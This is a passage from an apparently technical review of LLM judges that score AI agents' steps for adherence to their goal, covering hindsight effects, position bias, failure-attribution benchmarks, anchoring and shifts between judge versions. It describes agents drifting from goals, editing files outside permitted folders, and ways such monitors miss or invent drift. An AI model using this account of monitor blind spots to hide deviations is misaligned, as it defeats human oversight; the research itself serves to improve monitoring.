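| 12 | Puts the heated mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The agent made its mistake at step 6 and began to correct it at step 7, but the prefix score falls at step 7, from 0.79 to 0.22, so someone using these scores to find the mistake would pick the wrong step. Also showing the judge the immediate result made the scoring slightly worse, because it confirmed that the mug was now in the cabinet. When the judge saw the whole run, opening the microwave rose from last place among the twelve actions to fourth. This only partly corrected the judge's error, because the premature placement still scored higher than the step that undid it.

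The view also changed the trend, although the agent, its actions, the judge and the question were the same. Across all twelve steps, the prefix scores have a fitted slope of almost zero, while the whole-run scores rise by about 0.03 per step. Liu and colleagues chose this run as an illustration, so a difference this large may be unusual, but it is a good reason not to compare slopes from different views.

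JEV scored preparatory steps higher after seeing only part of the rest of the run. The score for opening the microwave rose from 0.18 to 0.66 once the judge was shown that the agent had then heated the mug. The score for going to the microwave stayed near 0.2 when a quarter of the remaining run was visible, and rose to 0.40 at half, which probably included the heating. A live monitor might therefore score such steps much better if it waited a few steps before settling on a score. The wait would have to be much longer in a software project, where a preparatory step may not become useful until a hundred steps later.

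### Asking about the step or about the outcome

Liu and colleagues also tested the question. They used 462 runs, each with at least one milestone, meaning an action that achieved a subgoal, and at least one action that changed nothing. They identified both kinds from the game's own records. JEV read the whole run each time and answered one of two questions about each action. Its average scores were:

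| Question | Milestones | Other actions | Actions that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this action help achieve the goal? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |
| Will the task succeed after this action? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |

Within a run, the question about helping separated milestones from useless actions by 0.36, compared with only 0.05 for the question about success. A judge that sees the whole run can work out how the task ended, and the ending is the same for every action, so the correct answer to the success question is nearly the same score at every step. An adherence curve made from these scores would be flat whatever the agent did, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent never drifted.

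When the judge sees only a prefix, it doesn't know how the run ends, so its answer about success can be informative about the step. Training results fit this account. Liu and colleagues used JEV's scores as extra rewards while training a small model on ALFWorld. With prefix scores, the trained model completed 78.3% of tasks when JEV was asked about helping and 79.0% when it was asked about success. With whole-run scores, the model completed 82.9% when JEV was asked about helping but 69.3% when it was asked about success, which was no better than the 72.8% from training without any step scores.

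The prompt about helping, unlike the other one, also told the judge that useful progress still counts if the agent later fails, and that an unnecessary detour is not useful just because the agent later succeeds. Some of the 0.36 may come from these two instructions. A researcher could easily add something similar to an adherence rubric.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, found that what the judge is asked also affects how well it detects faults. Mohammadi made each faulty run by planting one faulty step in a correct run from a simulated customer-support desk. The study measured paired discrimination, which is the judge's flag rate on the faulty runs minus its flag rate on the clean originals. The judge could read every step with either prompt. When the prompt asked only about the final reply, paired discrimination was 0.69 for faults that left the reply unchanged. When the prompt told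 the judge to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, for a score of 1.00. A scripted support desk has clear right answers, so open-ended tasks would probably be harder to judge.

For goal drift, "did this action help?" is still the wrong question, because it measures progress rather than adherence to the goal. Liu and colleagues did not test questions about an action's aim or whether it was permitted, so the advantage of narrow questions may be smaller for those questions.

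The study was also limited to two text-based environments and runs of at most 30 actions. Three of the six judges were models built to return typed answers, such as a score or a choice. The other three were general models that the researchers restricted to such answers, with reasoning turned off. Judges that reason at length about runs of several hundred steps could behave differently.

The scores were also far from accurate, even when the judges saw the whole run and were asked the better question. For each run, the researchers checked whether the actions that changed nothing got the lowest scores. Every judge missed more than half of these actions.

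These judges all see only the agent's actions and observations, not its reasoning. An agent's stated reasoning can sway a judge, so leaving it out removes one source of error but also removes evidence about what the agent was trying to do.

### Judging one screenshot at a time

In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), a judge that saw a phone agent's whole run agreed with human graders more closely than one that saw a single step at a time. Four people graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated iPhone, using 1,094 criteria that divided the tasks into checkable parts. The whole-run judge read all the screenshots and actions in order, while the other judged each step in a separate request with a single screenshot. Agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on task success and 0.69 on the criteria for the whole-run judge, compared with 0.61 and 0.51 for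 the single-screenshot judge.

The single-screenshot judge erred mostly by being too lenient. Of the about 360 criteria that the human graders had marked as unmet, it credited 188, or about half, while the whole-run judge credited 79. The whole-run judge overlooked 69 criteria that the agent had met, whereas the single-screenshot judge's published accuracy implies that it overlooked only about 20.

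The way Jang and colleagues combined the verdicts probably explains much of this. They took the maximum over all steps, so a criterion counted as met if the judge credited it at any step. The chance of a wrong credit therefore grows with the length of the run, as it does for false alarms. If a judge wrongly credited a criterion on 1% of screenshots, and these errors were independent, it would wrongly credit that criterion in 29% of runs of 34 steps, the average length here.

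The single-screenshot judge was also the only one of the two whose prompt included the agent's reasoning. The comparison therefore shows that this design did worse, but not how much of the loss came from seeing only one screenshot at a time. The maximum wouldn't affect an adherence curve, which plots each step's score separately.

Taking the maximum works especially badly for prohibitions. In the login run, one criterion might be that the agent changes files only inside `auth`. The agent meets this criterion at step 1 because it hasn't changed anything yet. If we take the maximum, the criterion would still count as met after the agent edits `utils` at step 6.

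### From 500 requests to one

*OSWorld-Pro* tried three designs before settling on a whole-run view. The table gives the approximate number of requests for an average run, which has 55 steps and nine subgoals.

| Design | What the judge reads | Requests per run | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query per step and subgoal | One step and one subgoal | 500, plus follow-up questions | All at once |
| One query per step | One step, all subgoals, and its labels for earlier steps | 55 | One after another |
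| One query per run | All steps and all subgoals | 1 | – |

Asking the judge about every pair of step and subgoal took many requests and ignored the order of the subgoals. The researchers therefore told the judge which subgoals it had assigned to earlier steps, and added the rule that limits a step to the latest subgoal or the next one. This cut the number of requests but made the process slow, because each request had to wait for the previous answer. They then noticed that the judge was mostly reusing information from earlier requests, so they put everything into a single request.

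Carrying labels forward can turn one error into several. The login run has three subgoals: find the cause, fix it, and add a test. If the judge labels step 3, where the agent runs the tests, as part of the fix, it can't go back under the rule and label steps 4 and 5 as looking for the cause, although that is what the agent was doing. Asking for everything in one request doesn't fully remove this problem. The final prompt kept the rule, and a language model writes its answer in order, so it can still see its labels for early steps when it labels later ones.

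Showing the judge the whole run also limited which models could be used, because a request could contain hundreds of screenshots and reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted such requests. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or text length. Text-only runs are much smaller, but the longest, such as some of the game-building runs, would probably still be too long.

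Cost depends on the number of requests as well as on the view. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) works out the costs of several ways to find the decisive mistake in a failed run. Sending $n$ steps of $T$ tokens each in a single request takes about $nT$ tokens, leaving aside the instructions. Sending a growing prefix for every step takes

$$T + 2T + \dots + nT = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,T$$

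For a run of 55 steps, the prefix view uses 28 times as many input tokens as a single request. Liu and colleagues sent a separate request for every action and included the whole run in each one. That method uses $n^2T$ tokens, or 55 times as many as a single request for the same 55-step run. They could afford it because their runs were short and JEV is cheap. The extra expense may still be worthwhile for long runs, because separate requests prevent one score from influencing the next.

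### Showing the judge its earlier scores

Showing a judge an earlier score can change its grade substantially. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and listed an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from scores below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Neither telling a model to ignore the earlier score nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the effect.

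An incorrect earlier label can also mislead the judge. In a test on classification data from industry, such labels turned about 10% of the judge's correct answers into errors.

In an adherence curve, one low score could therefore pull down the scores after it, making an agent that took a single odd step seem to have drifted for good. The size of the effect on agent runs is uncertain. The average drop for code review, the closest of the four kinds of text to an agent's work, was only 0.05 points, and a judge's own earlier scores, unlike random ones, carry some information. Still, a simple precaution is to judge each step in a separate request, as *Counsel* does, and to leave out the earlier scores.

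### Dating the start of drift

How much of the run the judge sees matters most when a researcher wants to find the step at which an agent began to drift. In the login run, the agent renames variables at step 9, just before the clear deviations at steps 10 and 11. A judge that sees only a prefix might treat the renaming as harmless tidying and place the start of the drift at step 10, while one that sees the whole run might treat it as the first sign of drift and place the start at step 9. Both readings are defensible. But if the judge that sees the whole run also marked down step 8, where the agent adds a useful test, it would be penalising that step for later deviations unrelated to it.

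With the prefix view, the judge can make the opposite error and mark a detour as the start of drift when it later turns out to be necessary. Examples are step 5, where the agent opens a file in another folder, and the trip to the microwave.

A researcher can measure how much a run's ending affects the scores of earlier steps by taking a run in which the agent kept to its goal, replacing the last few steps with misconduct, and scoring the unchanged steps again. If the judge sees the whole run, any consistent fall in those scores comes from the new ending. A judge that sees only the run up to the step it is scoring reads the same text both times, so its scores can differ only through random noise. Liu and colleagues showed that hindsight changes scores, but they did not run this test, so the size of the effect on adherence scores remains unknown.

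Unfinished runs cause a further problem for hindsight, because the judge has few or no later steps to help it interpret the final ones. If an agent runs out of time while preparing something, the judge never sees what the preparation was for, and the curve may dip at the end even though the agent was still pursuing its goal. Such runs are common. When Jang and colleagues gave five leading models extra data about the phone's interface, 51% of the failed runs had used all 50 permitted steps.

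If the budget allows, it is safest to score the steps around a suspected change twice, once from the prefix (the run up to each step) and once from the whole run. If both curves fall at the same step, the choice of view is unlikely to be the cause. If only the prefix curve falls, the agent was probably taking a detour. If only the whole-run curve falls, someone should read those steps, because the lower scores may reflect an early sign of drift or just the ending's influence on the judge.

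## Does a step's position or the run's length change its score?

Judges are worse at locating errors in long runs than in short ones, but the published results don't show whether a judge would score the same action differently at step 100 than at step 5. Scoring a run under two views wouldn't reveal such an effect, because the effect could lower the late scores under both views.

### Three effects called position bias

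Researchers use "position bias" for several effects. It often means order preference, where a judge comparing two answers favours the first (or the second) regardless of quality. It can also mean uneven attention, where a judge overlooks material in some parts of a long input, or a depth effect, where a judge scores the same action differently late in a run than early on.

The judge rates each step without choosing between two alternatives, so order preference can't directly distort an adherence curve, but uneven attention can. In the invented login run, the rule against changing files outside `auth` is at the top of the judge's input. If the run had 200 steps instead of twelve, a judge that reads everything up to step 190 might overlook the rule and miss a breach it would have caught at step 6.

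A step's position can also affect its score even when the judge reads everything carefully. The judge might accept a look through the files at step 2 but treat another at step 190 as stalling, because it expects the agent to be finishing by then.

### How a judge can create drift or hide it

Suppose that a judge flags every step it considers deviating, for example by scoring it below 3. Across many runs, let $p(t)$ be the share of steps at position $t$ that truly deviate, and let $Se(t)$ and $Sp(t)$ be the judge's sensitivity and specificity there. The judge correctly flags a share $p(t)\,Se(t)$ of all steps at that position. It also wrongly flags some of the adherent steps, which make up $1 - p(t)$ of the total. The flag rate is the sum of the two:

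$$q(t) = p(t)\,Se(t) + (1 - p(t))(1 - Sp(t))$$

The table works through two cases.

| Case | Part of run | True deviation rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent drift | Early | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| Apparent drift | Late | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.188 |
| Hidden drift | Early | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| Hidden drift | Late | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.096 |

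When the judge's specificity falls, its flag rate nearly doubles even though the agent deviates no more often than it did earlier in the run. When its sensitivity halves instead, the flag rate stays level even though the agent deviates twice as often. If there are equal numbers of early and late steps, the judge is right about more than 91% of steps in both cases, so high overall accuracy wouldn't reveal either problem.

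Constant error rates do much less damage. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$q(t) = (1 - Sp) + p(t)\,(Se + Sp - 1)$$

If the judge's sensitivity ($Se$) and specificity ($Sp$) don't change during the run, the flag rate has the same shape as the true deviation rate, but shifted and compressed. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, a rise in true deviations from 0.10 to 0.20 would appear as a rise in flags from 0.098 to 0.176. Someone who knows the error rates can reverse this calculation to estimate the true deviation rate.

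A small change in specificity affects the flag rate more than an equal change in sensitivity, because most steps are adherent. At a deviation rate of 0.10, a 10-point fall in specificity adds 9 points to the flag rate, while a 10-point fall in sensitivity removes only 1. A modest change in the judge can therefore produce false drift, but only a very large change would hide a doubling of deviations.

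### What comparisons of two answers show

Most research on position bias concerns order preference, and its results are weak evidence about adherence curves. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, which tests judges on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. When judges had to choose between two texts, they saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results. On creative writing, with no rubric, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people's preferences 51% of the time, and Qwen3-32B with reasoning agreed 64% of the time. A judge that always chose the first text would average 50%, the same as one that guessed, so averages this low don't show whether a judge favored one position or guessed.

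The benchmark also doesn't isolate the effect of length. Given a rubric, Qwen3-Max agreed with human rankings on 80% of comparisons of the structure of scientific surveys, which averaged about 28,800 tokens, but on only 59% of creative-writing pairs, whose texts averaged about 3,500. The longer texts were evidently not harder for this judge, but surveys and creative writing differ in more than length.

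*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measured order preference more directly, though with only one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. KC took ten good answers in each of four languages, damaged them in five ways, and asked the judge which version was better. In English, the judge chose the good answer 7 percentage points more often when it came first. It gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs in English and 48% in Swahili. A judge can therefore have little order preference on average and still give unstable verdicts on individual pairs.

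One way KC damaged answers was to pad them with repeated sentences. The judge preferred the padded answer in 3 of 40 judgments in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi.

*BabelJudge* also defines a padding test for agents, which adds redundant, repeated steps to a good run and measures how often the judge prefers the longer version. The paper reports no results from this or its other agent tests, so whether judges prefer longer runs remains open. The test also compares whole runs, and a judge that is unaffected by length in those comparisons could still score late steps more harshly.

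### Locating the first wrong step

Studies in which a judge must find an agent's decisive mistake come closer to step-level scoring. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, three experts marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Of these runs, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from one hand-crafted system and average 52 steps, with the longest reaching 130.

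*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reran this test in 2026 with GPT-4o, by then an old model. GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 6.9%. The original study found 53.4% and 3.5% when the judge didn't know the correct answer to the task. Naming the agent is much easier because the team has only a few members, and a judge can name the right one even when it blames the wrong action.

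*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each judge named the right step. In the "all at once" method, the judge reads the whole run and names a step. In the "step by step" method, it reads the run in order and stops at the first step it considers mistaken.

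| Judge | Method | Short generated runs | Long hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | All at once | 14.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 20.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | All at once | 18.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | Step by step | 24.3 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Step by step | 50.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Step by step | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Step by step | 42.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Step by step | 46.0 | 39.3 |
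| Claude Opus 5 | Step by step | 50.8 | 35.7 |
| No judge: random step | – | 12.1 | 5.1 |
| No judge: longest step | – | 16–19 | 19.5 |

Zheng and colleagues describe the method for the five newest models only as direct prompting, but it was probably the step-by-step method, because their figures for smaller models match their step-by-step results. The newer models are clearly better, though they still miss the right step in most of the long runs. Judging from the reported percentages, the test set had only about 28 long runs, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 is four runs. Picking the longest step beat both GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the long runs, with either method.

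The two kinds of run come from different agent systems, so the gap between the columns may not be due to length. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* gives a better comparison by dividing only the hand-crafted runs into five groups by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130. All three of its methods became less accurate as runs grew longer, especially at identifying the step that caused the failure, where accuracy was near zero in the longest group.

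However, accuracy would fall with length even if the judge treated every step alike. To locate a mistake at step $k$ with the step-by-step method, the judge must leave the $k-1$ earlier steps unflagged and then flag the right one. If its errors are independent, the chance of this is

$$Sp^{\,k-1} \times Se$$

A judge with a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.80 at every step would locate a mistake at step 5 in 74% of runs, at step 50 in 30%, and at step 100 in 11%. A judge that reads the whole run at once also has more steps to choose from in a longer run. These results are therefore poor evidence of a depth effect, though they show that long runs are hard to diagnose.

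The comparison of methods gives some evidence that judges attend unevenly to a long run. On the long runs, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two smaller open models all did better when they judged step by step than when they judged the whole run at once. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* attributes this to the difficulty of retrieving specific information from a long input. But a model judging step by step also answers an easier question, whether this particular step contains a mistake. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask the same question each time and vary only where the relevant information appears.

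Some evidence suggests that judges fail to use information they have taken in. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of seven small open models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the mistaken step in 28.6% of the long runs (eight runs), while the model's own answers did so in at most 7.1% (two runs). These counts are small, and a classifier trained on labelled steps might rely on superficial signs of a mistake, so the result doesn't prove that the model understood what had gone wrong.

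### Late steps can look worse because of an early mistake

A score can also fall late in a run because of an earlier mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* calls this downstream contamination. In one example, a team of agents had to find the price of mailing a DVD to Colombia with three carriers. An agent told to look up DHL clicked on a FedEx tool instead and returned an empty form. The agent in charge recorded FedEx as done, and every later turn relied on that record. A method that scored each step from a model's internal activity gave its worst score to a later consequence of the mistake instead of the mistake itself.

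The researchers tried to correct for position by subtracting a penalty that grew with step number, but this raised accuracy on the short runs only from 39.2% to 40.7%. If position itself had caused the problem, the correction should have fixed it. Tracing problems in later steps back to the steps they drew on raised accuracy to 47.6%. So the scores seem to have reflected how steps depended on each other more than their position, at least in runs of up to ten steps.

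This could look like drift on an adherence curve, but the team in the DVD example was still trying to find the prices. If a judge marks down every step that rests on the early mistake, the curve falls and stays low, even though no later step has departed from the goal. A rubric based on what the agent was trying to achieve with each action, given what it believed at the time, should reduce this problem.

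### When a benchmark rewards the wrong thing

A judge can score well on a benchmark because it favours late steps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When that plants one error in each run. In 3,276 runs by an agent system called smolagents, the planted error was in the final step 52.1% of the time, so a judge that always named the final step would be right that often without reading the run. For another system, MathChat, it would be right 78.8% of the time. On runs by two systems that analyse video, always naming the final step was right 63.3% of the time on average, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4.1.

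A judge that becomes stricter towards the end of a run would do well on these benchmarks, so high accuracy on them is not evidence that a judge's scores are independent of a step's position.

Wording alone can also reveal the planted errors. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that uses the agent's reasoning from one step at a time, without the goal or any other step. It found the faulty step in 95.2% of the smolagents runs and in all 311 runs by ALFAgent, which plays the household game ALFWorld. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs. In one of these, the agent can't find a cellphone and reasons that a CD is functionally the same kind of device. A careful reader might spot that mistake from that step alone, so the classifier may be detecting real errors or traces of how the benchmark's makers planted them. Either way, a high score on these runs doesn't show that a judge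 has checked the step against the goal or the rest of the run.

Whether a judge exploits such cues seems to depend on how it was trained. In the ALFAgent runs, the recorded reasoning stops right after the faulty step. Xu and Gao trained four small judges on the benchmark's labels, and all four scored at least 99.7%. Their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4.2 and 9.0 points. A near-perfect score from a judge trained on a benchmark's own labels is therefore especially suspect.

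Results on natural errors are more informative than results on planted ones. In another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that reads one turn at a time located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Mohammadi reports perfect detection of planted faults at a support desk, which may also overstate how well the judge would detect natural ones.

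A claim about a judge's accuracy should also include the accuracy of a simple position rule and the judge's accuracy on the cases that rule gets wrong. For one of the video systems, always naming the final step missed 45 of 168 errors, and GPT-4.1 found 27 of those 45. So GPT-4.1 was doing more than guessing the final step, although the rule was still more accurate overall.

A rough check of Xu and Gao's data shows no clear preference for late steps. When GPT-4.1 named the wrong step in an ALFAgent run, it chose one after the true error in 68% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 79%. Wrong answers scattered at random would have come after the true error about as often, because the errors tended to occur early, around step 9 of 30 on average, and about 73% of the other steps came after them.

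The same experiments suggest that a judge's sensitivity can change during a run even if a step's position doesn't itself affect the score. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning, three judges' accuracy fell from 56–59% to 11–15%. If an agent writes less reasoning as a run goes on, a judge could miss more of its late deviations. Sensitivity also varied with the type of error. GPT-4.1 found only 8 of 53 errors in which the agent announced a repetitive loop in its reasoning, but 175 of 257 other errors. If loops become more common late in a run, that alone will lower sensitivity there.

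### Testing for a depth effect directly

The most direct test is to give the judge the same step at different positions in a run. In the login run, a researcher could take step 5, where the agent sensibly opens a file in `utils`, and step 10, where it restyles an unrelated page, then insert 10, 50 or 100 neutral steps before each and have the judge score them again. The test needs both adherent and deviating steps to measure specificity and sensitivity.

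Several versions of the test would help to separate the possible causes:

| Change to the run | What stays the same | What a changed score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber the steps, so that step 5 becomes step 105 | All other text | The judge reacts to the number itself |
| Insert neutral steps before the step | The step and its result | The judge reacts to depth or to the amount of text |
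| Lengthen earlier tool outputs with irrelevant text | The number of steps | The judge reacts to the amount of text |
| Insert neutral steps after the step, with the whole run visible | The step and everything before it | The judge reacts to the length of the run |

Neutral padding is hard to find. If the agent reads 100 files before fixing a small bug, a judge could reasonably mark it as having drifted from its goal. The padding should therefore suit the size of the task, and people should confirm that it doesn't change the correct score. The researcher should also score each version several times to separate the effect of the padding from noise.

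Moving an action within the existing run is harder because its meaning often depends on what came before. For example, running the tests from step 7 at step 4 would serve no purpose, because nothing has been edited yet. Moving an action works best when it would be wrong anywhere in the run, such as upgrading unrelated libraries.

Xu and Gao's experiment with adding reasoning to the later steps is close to a padding test, but they added text after the error instead of before it, left the number of steps at 30, and asked the judge to name one faulty step instead of scoring each one. A neutral sentence, repeated in every later step, changed the accuracy of three judges by between −2.6 and +4.5 points. Reasoning about the task had more effect on Claude Sonnet 5, whose accuracy fell by 9.0 points. These modest effects are mildly reassuring, but they don't show how a step's score would change if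 100 more steps came before it.

A researcher who already has scores from many runs can do a weaker check without new experiments. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a trained model that scores each action in ALFWorld. The kind of step explained 39% of the variation in its scores, and the agent's eventual win or loss explained 7%. A researcher could add step number to the same calculation and see whether it explains any variation among steps of the same kind. Even if it does, the result wouldn't be conclusive, because a late search for a file may be less justified than an early one and should then score differently.

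A padding test would also need fewer human labels than a comparison of naturally early and late steps, because the researcher can reuse each labelled step at every depth. Suppose people have labelled 200 adherent and 50 deviating steps, and the judge scores each one at a shallow and a deep position. If its specificity fell from 0.98 at the shallow position to 0.88 at the deep one, the number of adherent steps it wrongly flagged would rise from about 4 to 24. If its sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.40, the number of deviating steps it caught would fall from about 40 to 20. Both differences would be far too large to be due to chance.

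## Does the judge itself change over time?

A judge's scores often shift when a new version replaces the old one, and the shift can be larger than the drift a researcher hopes to detect. Newer versions have been stricter about as often as more lenient. Most of this evidence comes from judges that graded essays, research proposals and conference papers, so applying it to judges of agents' actions is an inference.

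### Five sources of change

| What changes | Example | Effect on adherence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the model's answers vary | The judge gives step 9 of the login run a 3, then a 2 | Adds noise |
| The model version | The researcher moves to the provider's latest release | Can shift, reorder or flatten the scores |
| The service behind an unchanged model name | The provider updates the model or the software that runs it | The same, but without warning |
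| The prompt | The researcher rewords the rubric | Can be as large as the effect of a new version |
| Strictness within one long session | The judge grows harsher after scoring many bad steps | Can look like drift in the agent |

Random variation is the easiest to measure, because the researcher only has to score the same items again. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve models each grade 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. Differences between a model's repeated grades accounted for 7.8% of the variation in scores, while differences in average strictness between models accounted for 16.7%. At least 38% of the variation between each model's repeated grades came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Averaging a model's repeated scores removes much of this noise but doesn't correct for how strict the model is.

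Unannounced changes are the hardest to study. Researchers reach most leading models through the provider's servers, and the name they request doesn't always refer to a fixed version. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists changes in the model over time among the threats to valid evaluation. Sunkavalli looked for such changes by having every model grade the same twelve essays at three points during the study, but found only that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable partway through. None of the studies below caught a provider changing a judge's scoring without notice, so they give no estimate of how often it happens.

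### How rescoring half the runs creates a false difference

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether longer instructions help an agent keep to its goal. They collect 50 runs with short instructions and 50 with long ones, and the length in fact makes no difference. The judge gives both groups an average adherence score of 4.2 out of 5. The researcher then fixes a formatting fault in the records of the long-instruction runs and has the judge score those runs again. By then the provider has released a new version of the judge that scores every step 0.3 points lower.

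| Runs | Average from the old version | Version behind the final scores | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with short instructions | 4.2 | Old | 4.2 |
| 50 with long instructions | 4.2 | New | 3.9 |

The long instructions now seem to harm adherence. If the runs' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 0.1, so the false difference is three standard errors and looks highly significant. With 500 runs in each group, it would be more than nine.

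The same thing can happen within a run. If the new version of the judge scores only the second half of every run, perhaps because the scoring job stopped and resumed a week later, the adherence curve drops by 0.3 at the midpoint. A straight line fitted to the curve falls by about 0.45 from start to finish, which is more than the judge's own shift of 0.3.

Choosing at random which runs to rescore would prevent a systematic difference between the groups, but it would add noise. Scoring every run with the same version of the judge is better. Providers withdraw old versions, so this may have to be the new one, and researchers should keep the full record of every run so that they can rescore it.

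### How far new versions have moved scores

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, which the exam's rubric marks out of 1,000.

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
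| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be due to chance. Two consecutive updates of Claude Sonnet moved the scores in opposite directions. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, its results would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if the students wrote equally well.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found larger changes in peer review. Twenty models reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and rated each from 1 to 4. Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's on 183 randomly drawn papers. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's was 53 points lower than Gemini 3.8 Flash's on 60 papers.

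On a smaller sample, the share of papers that Opus would accept fell unevenly across versions, from 82% (4.6) to 46% (4.7), 54% (4.8), 17% (5) and 12% (5.5). Human reviewers gave 31% of their reviews of these papers a 3 or 4. Noise can't explain a fall this large. Of the 22 papers that both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reviewed, 15 went from accept to reject and none went the other way. Rerunning either version changed the decision on only one paper.

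The threshold makes these changes look larger than they were. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a fall of 52 percentage points in the share of 3s lowers the average rating by only about half a point. Reporting the share of steps that score below a threshold is likely to exaggerate changes in the same way if the judge gives many steps a score near that threshold.

A new version of the judge can change the level of the scores much more than the ranking. Guo also asked each model where a paper stood among all submissions. On 57 papers, the answers from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 and 0.94, so the ranking had changed somewhat too. Comparing two agents scored by the same version is therefore safer than making a claim about either agent's level of adherence.

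Part of the change was in the criticisms the newer models made. Guo removed the ratings from the written reviews and had each version rate the other's criticisms. Replacing the older version's criticisms with the newer version's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. When Guo had the Opus reviews rewritten in a uniform, neutral style, those from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's and 87% of the older version's. If that check is right, most of the additional weaknesses Opus 5.5 listed were real.

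A judge of agents could change in the same way. A newer version could give lower scores because it detects more small departures from the goal or because it deducts more for each one. Saving the judge's written reasons along with its scores would help a researcher tell these two changes apart.

### Offset, weights and response curve

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe how a new version can differ from an old one. In slightly simplified notation, they write a judge's score for an item as

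$$s = f(w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_k z_k + a)$$

Each $z$ is the judge's assessment of the item on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty. The weights $w$ set how much each criterion counts, $a$ is an offset that makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall, and $f$ is a response curve that turns the total into a score. For adherence, the criteria could be whether a step serves the goal, makes progress and stays within the agent's permissions.

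| Failure | What changes | What the researcher sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | The offset $a$ | Scores rise or fall, but items keep their order | Convert old scores to the new scale |
| Changed order | The weights $w$ | Some items change places | Score the old items again |
| Lost resolution | The response curve $f$ becomes nearly flat | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new version with this prompt |

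Converting old scores to the new judge's scale can't correct for a change in how the judge ranks steps. In the invented login run, the old judge gave a 3 to both step 4, where the agent reads the release notes, and step 9, where it renames variables. Suppose a new version puts more weight on whether a step serves the goal, and gives step 4 a 4 and step 9 a 2. A formula that converts the old scores would still give both steps the same score, because both started with a 3.

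Lost resolution is the most serious of the three, because the scores no longer carry the information that the researcher needs.

### Three pairs of versions on the same proposals

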